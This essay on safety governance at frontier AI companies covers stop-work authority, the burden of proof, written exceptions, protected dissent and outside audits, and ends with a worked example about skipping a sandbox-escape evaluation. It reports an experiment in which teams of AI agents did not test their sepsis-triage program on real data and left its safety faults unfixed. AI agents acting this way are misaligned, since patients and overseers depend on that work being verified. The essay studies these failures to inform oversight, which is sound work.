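### Authority to stop work

In one arrangement, someone can halt a test, a training run or a release, and nobody whose targets depend on the schedule can overrule the decision. Barkett and colleagues recommend it because NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch.

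The best evidence for it comes from the flight deck, with the limits Leveson and colleagues describe. An experiment with AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a file system, also bears on who should have the authority. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

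The program could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if the program sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, which is above the cost goal. The agents had to choose, and the teams mostly chose worse than the single agent did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

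Diffusion of responsibility explained most of this gap. Agents in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part of the work. Neither having the agents review each other's work nor telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety reliably helped. The most effective approach was to name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these measures brought the teams back to about the single agent's level on the sepsis task. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, one model's teams still fell 8 points short.

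This seems to conflict with the example of the carrier, where everybody is responsible. Shared responsibility may work there because a sailor can see a loose cable from where he stands. Each programmer saw only one of the eight modules, and nobody had the job of looking at the whole.

The result may not carry over to people, though. The agents shared a goal, had no careers, bonuses or bosses to worry about, and faced no rival about to finish first. The lead could fix a fault without persuading anyone, whereas a safety lead at NASA could not have redesigned the booster joint over a weekend. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Anthropic's models. The experiment supports making one person responsible for the safety of the whole system, but it provides little evidence about whether colleagues would let that person delay a release.

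Under urgency, people who have the authority to halt work may stop using it. A safety lead, like the second officer in the two-person rule, has to be willing to refuse. Each needless halt is also a bigger setback in a race, so managers will find it harder to keep their promise not to punish people for calling one.

AI companies had adopted this arrangement only in part. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of that December. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Stelling and colleagues scored policies from twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found it often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. The scores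 rate written policies, and a company may do better or worse in practice. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would specify who can stop a run.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof decides whether work goes ahead. If it falls on the people who want to proceed, work waits until they have shown that it is safe enough. Challenger's last launch is the main evidence for this arrangement, because Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe and could not. Barkett and colleagues also conclude from NASA's record that each new generation of AI systems needs its own safety evidence, and that earlier releases count as precedent but not as proof.

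The wording of a policy can shift the burden of proof without anyone noticing. As METR quotes it, Meta's policy was to stop development if the company assessed a model as having reached a critical level of risk that it could not reduce. A rule like that stops work only after someone finds the danger, so it has no effect if the team never runs the evaluation. OpenAI's policy came closer to putting the burden of proof on the developer, at least for models it had already classed as highly capable in some dangerous area, because it would not release them until it had sufficiently minimised the risks.

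People in a hurry can meet a vague standard, such as one that relies on the word "sufficiently", by lowering it. Leveson and colleagues note that an organisation which simply put safety first would never launch a spacecraft, so a usable rule has to state how much risk is acceptable. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on this, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable definition. Several companies also measured their risk against their competitors', so if they all become more dangerous together, each can still report that it is no worse than the rest.

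OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious security alerts is a much better example because it states who must show what by when. But it applies to alerts during a run, not to the decision to release a model.

### Exceptions in writing

When a rule should be waived, a written exception records which rule is waived, why, who is responsible and when the exception expires. The expiry date matters because exceptions tend to become normal practice. At NASA, for example, a manager waived the same launch constraint for six flights in a row. Crisis standards of care, by contrast, require hospitals to reassess each patient every day.

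Those examples are suggestive, but they don't isolate the effect of an expiry date. There is more direct evidence for making exceptions openly. *Organizational Learning From Hidden Improvisation* (Macpherson, Breslin and Akinci, 2021) draws on interviews with 59 people in a British fire service about 34 incidents in which crews had departed from procedure, mostly to save lives. National guidance allows crews to adapt procedures after a quick risk assessment, but they still tended to hide what they had done because they feared censure. Managers usually found out only if the departures were frequent, large or connected to other breaches, so the service rarely learned whether the rule or the crew had been wrong. It learned more where crews trusted a middle manager enough to tell him what had happened, and he could explain it to his superiors.

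A form for exceptions will fail if signing it is riskier than quietly breaking the rule. It can also fail if signing is too easy, especially when the person who wants the exception is allowed to grant it. Urgency makes this second problem worse because the emergency that justified the exception is usually still going on when the exception expires. One remedy is to make each renewal harder than the last by requiring a more senior signature and new evidence.

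OpenAI's clause on rivals has some of these features, but it sets no expiry date for adjustments. Changes to a whole policy have often been harder to follow. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification, which leaves outsiders unable to tell a sensible update from a retreat. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of a material change, but it does not require them to publish a one-off exception.

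### Dissent that gets an answer

Barkett and colleagues found that before all three disasters they studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels and managers used proper channels to overrule them. The people who objected were free to speak but had no power to make anyone deal with their objections. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to deliver. Kroll and colleagues would go further and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong.

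The argument for requiring managers to answer objections in writing is that they may discover they can't explain why an objection is wrong, and that they will be easier to hold to account later. No experiment shows that this requirement changes decisions. On the evening before Challenger's launch, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed and nobody spoke, so inviting objections is not always enough.

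Under California's Senate Bill 53, a frontier AI developer may not stop some of its staff from reporting certain dangers or violations, or punish them for doing so. These staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident.

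Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their officers and directors every quarter. They have something close to a duty to answer, because they must send the person who made the report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a fault would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The protection also does not extend to reports made to the press or the public. The timetable for updates is far too slow when companies are racing to release models. A company can decide to release a model within days, and an employee who objects may not get her first update until the model has been in use for three weeks.

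A duty to answer objections also has a drawback, because anyone who wants to delay a project can keep filing them. Deadlines for objections and replies would limit this, but people with little time will write short, empty replies, so someone who does not need the project finished has to read them.

### Inspection by outsiders

Outsiders can check whether a company is keeping its own rules, and they don't share its deadlines. They can still lose their independence, as the American aviation regulator did over the 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues report that the regulator's managers overruled its own engineers when they raised concerns. The researchers want evaluators who do not depend on the company for money or access and who publish their findings, as American air-accident investigators do.

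On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check those controls and make sure staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports.

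The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on with officials in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that each company will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

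This is more than most of these companies had. Seven of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero even on internal audit. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline for auditors just by signing a contract.

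There may also be too few auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* warned in January of a shortage of qualified organisations, though its comparison with product-testing laboratories suggests that demand can eventually create them. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will not have time to wait for that. More fundamentally, Kroll and colleagues count audits that look only at the model among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because accidents come from the whole system of people, incentives and machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly meets this objection by asking auditors to examine raw test results and internal analyses, and to check whether staff actively look for hidden faults.

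Urgency can shorten a safety review before it begins. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test their most powerful models before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for these reviews. Trump worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China, and the final version allowed up to 30 days. The government also kept its framework for the reviews confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish it, since outsiders cannot judge a review without knowing what the reviewers check.

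### A request to skip an evaluation

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks, after a two-week evaluation of whether the model can break out of a sandbox. On Monday the product team hears that a rival will release a similar model on Friday, and asks to skip the evaluation and release on Thursday.

Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw of this kind, and that the evaluation would catch four such flaws out of five and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it still has the flaw is

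(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

Skipping the evaluation therefore means releasing at a risk of 5 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The company had decided earlier, when it was under less pressure, to release nothing with a risk above 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a real company would be much less sure of its estimates.

When an independent authority can stop work, the product team cannot approve its own request. The request goes to the head of evaluations, who reports to the board committee and whose bonus does not depend on the release date. She can refuse it on Monday afternoon. The head of product may appeal to the committee, but the model stays where it is until the committee decides.

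The team has to show that the risk is below 2 per cent without the evaluation; she does not have to show that the model is dangerous. The previous model's clean record is not enough, since the new one is better at hacking, and the rival's release date is no evidence about this model. The team might reply that the rival's model is more dangerous and that releasing first would keep people from using it. It would then need evidence for both claims, and the second is implausible for most products. Customers can switch on Friday, so the company mainly stands to lose sales this week.

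The committee may still want to grant the team a written exception. It could let 50 known customers use the model from Thursday, with no internet access for the model and staff watching what it does. The exception would name the executive responsible for it and expire after 14 days. The evaluation would start at once and run while customers use the model. If the evaluation is late or the model fails it, access would end automatically when the exception expires. An extension would require a new request with new evidence.

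An evaluator thinks that even this is unsafe, because the model might find a way onto the internet from a customer's computer. Under protected dissent, the executive must answer her in writing before Thursday, and the committee must see both her written objection and the reply. If the executive ignores her, Senate Bill 53 may help, because it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Skipping a promised evaluation could therefore be a violation that she is entitled to report. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that expects to earn far more than that from an early release might choose to pay the fine.

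The outside auditor would hear about the exception the same day and would see the raw results of the evaluation instead of a summary. An auditor who also inspected the rival could determine whether the rival has finished its own evaluation, which nobody inside either company can settle. If it has, the team is wrong to think its competitor is reckless. If it hasn't, both companies could at least ask the auditor to confirm that each will wait for the other. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and there is no common test, so for now even two honest auditors might mean different things by "finished".
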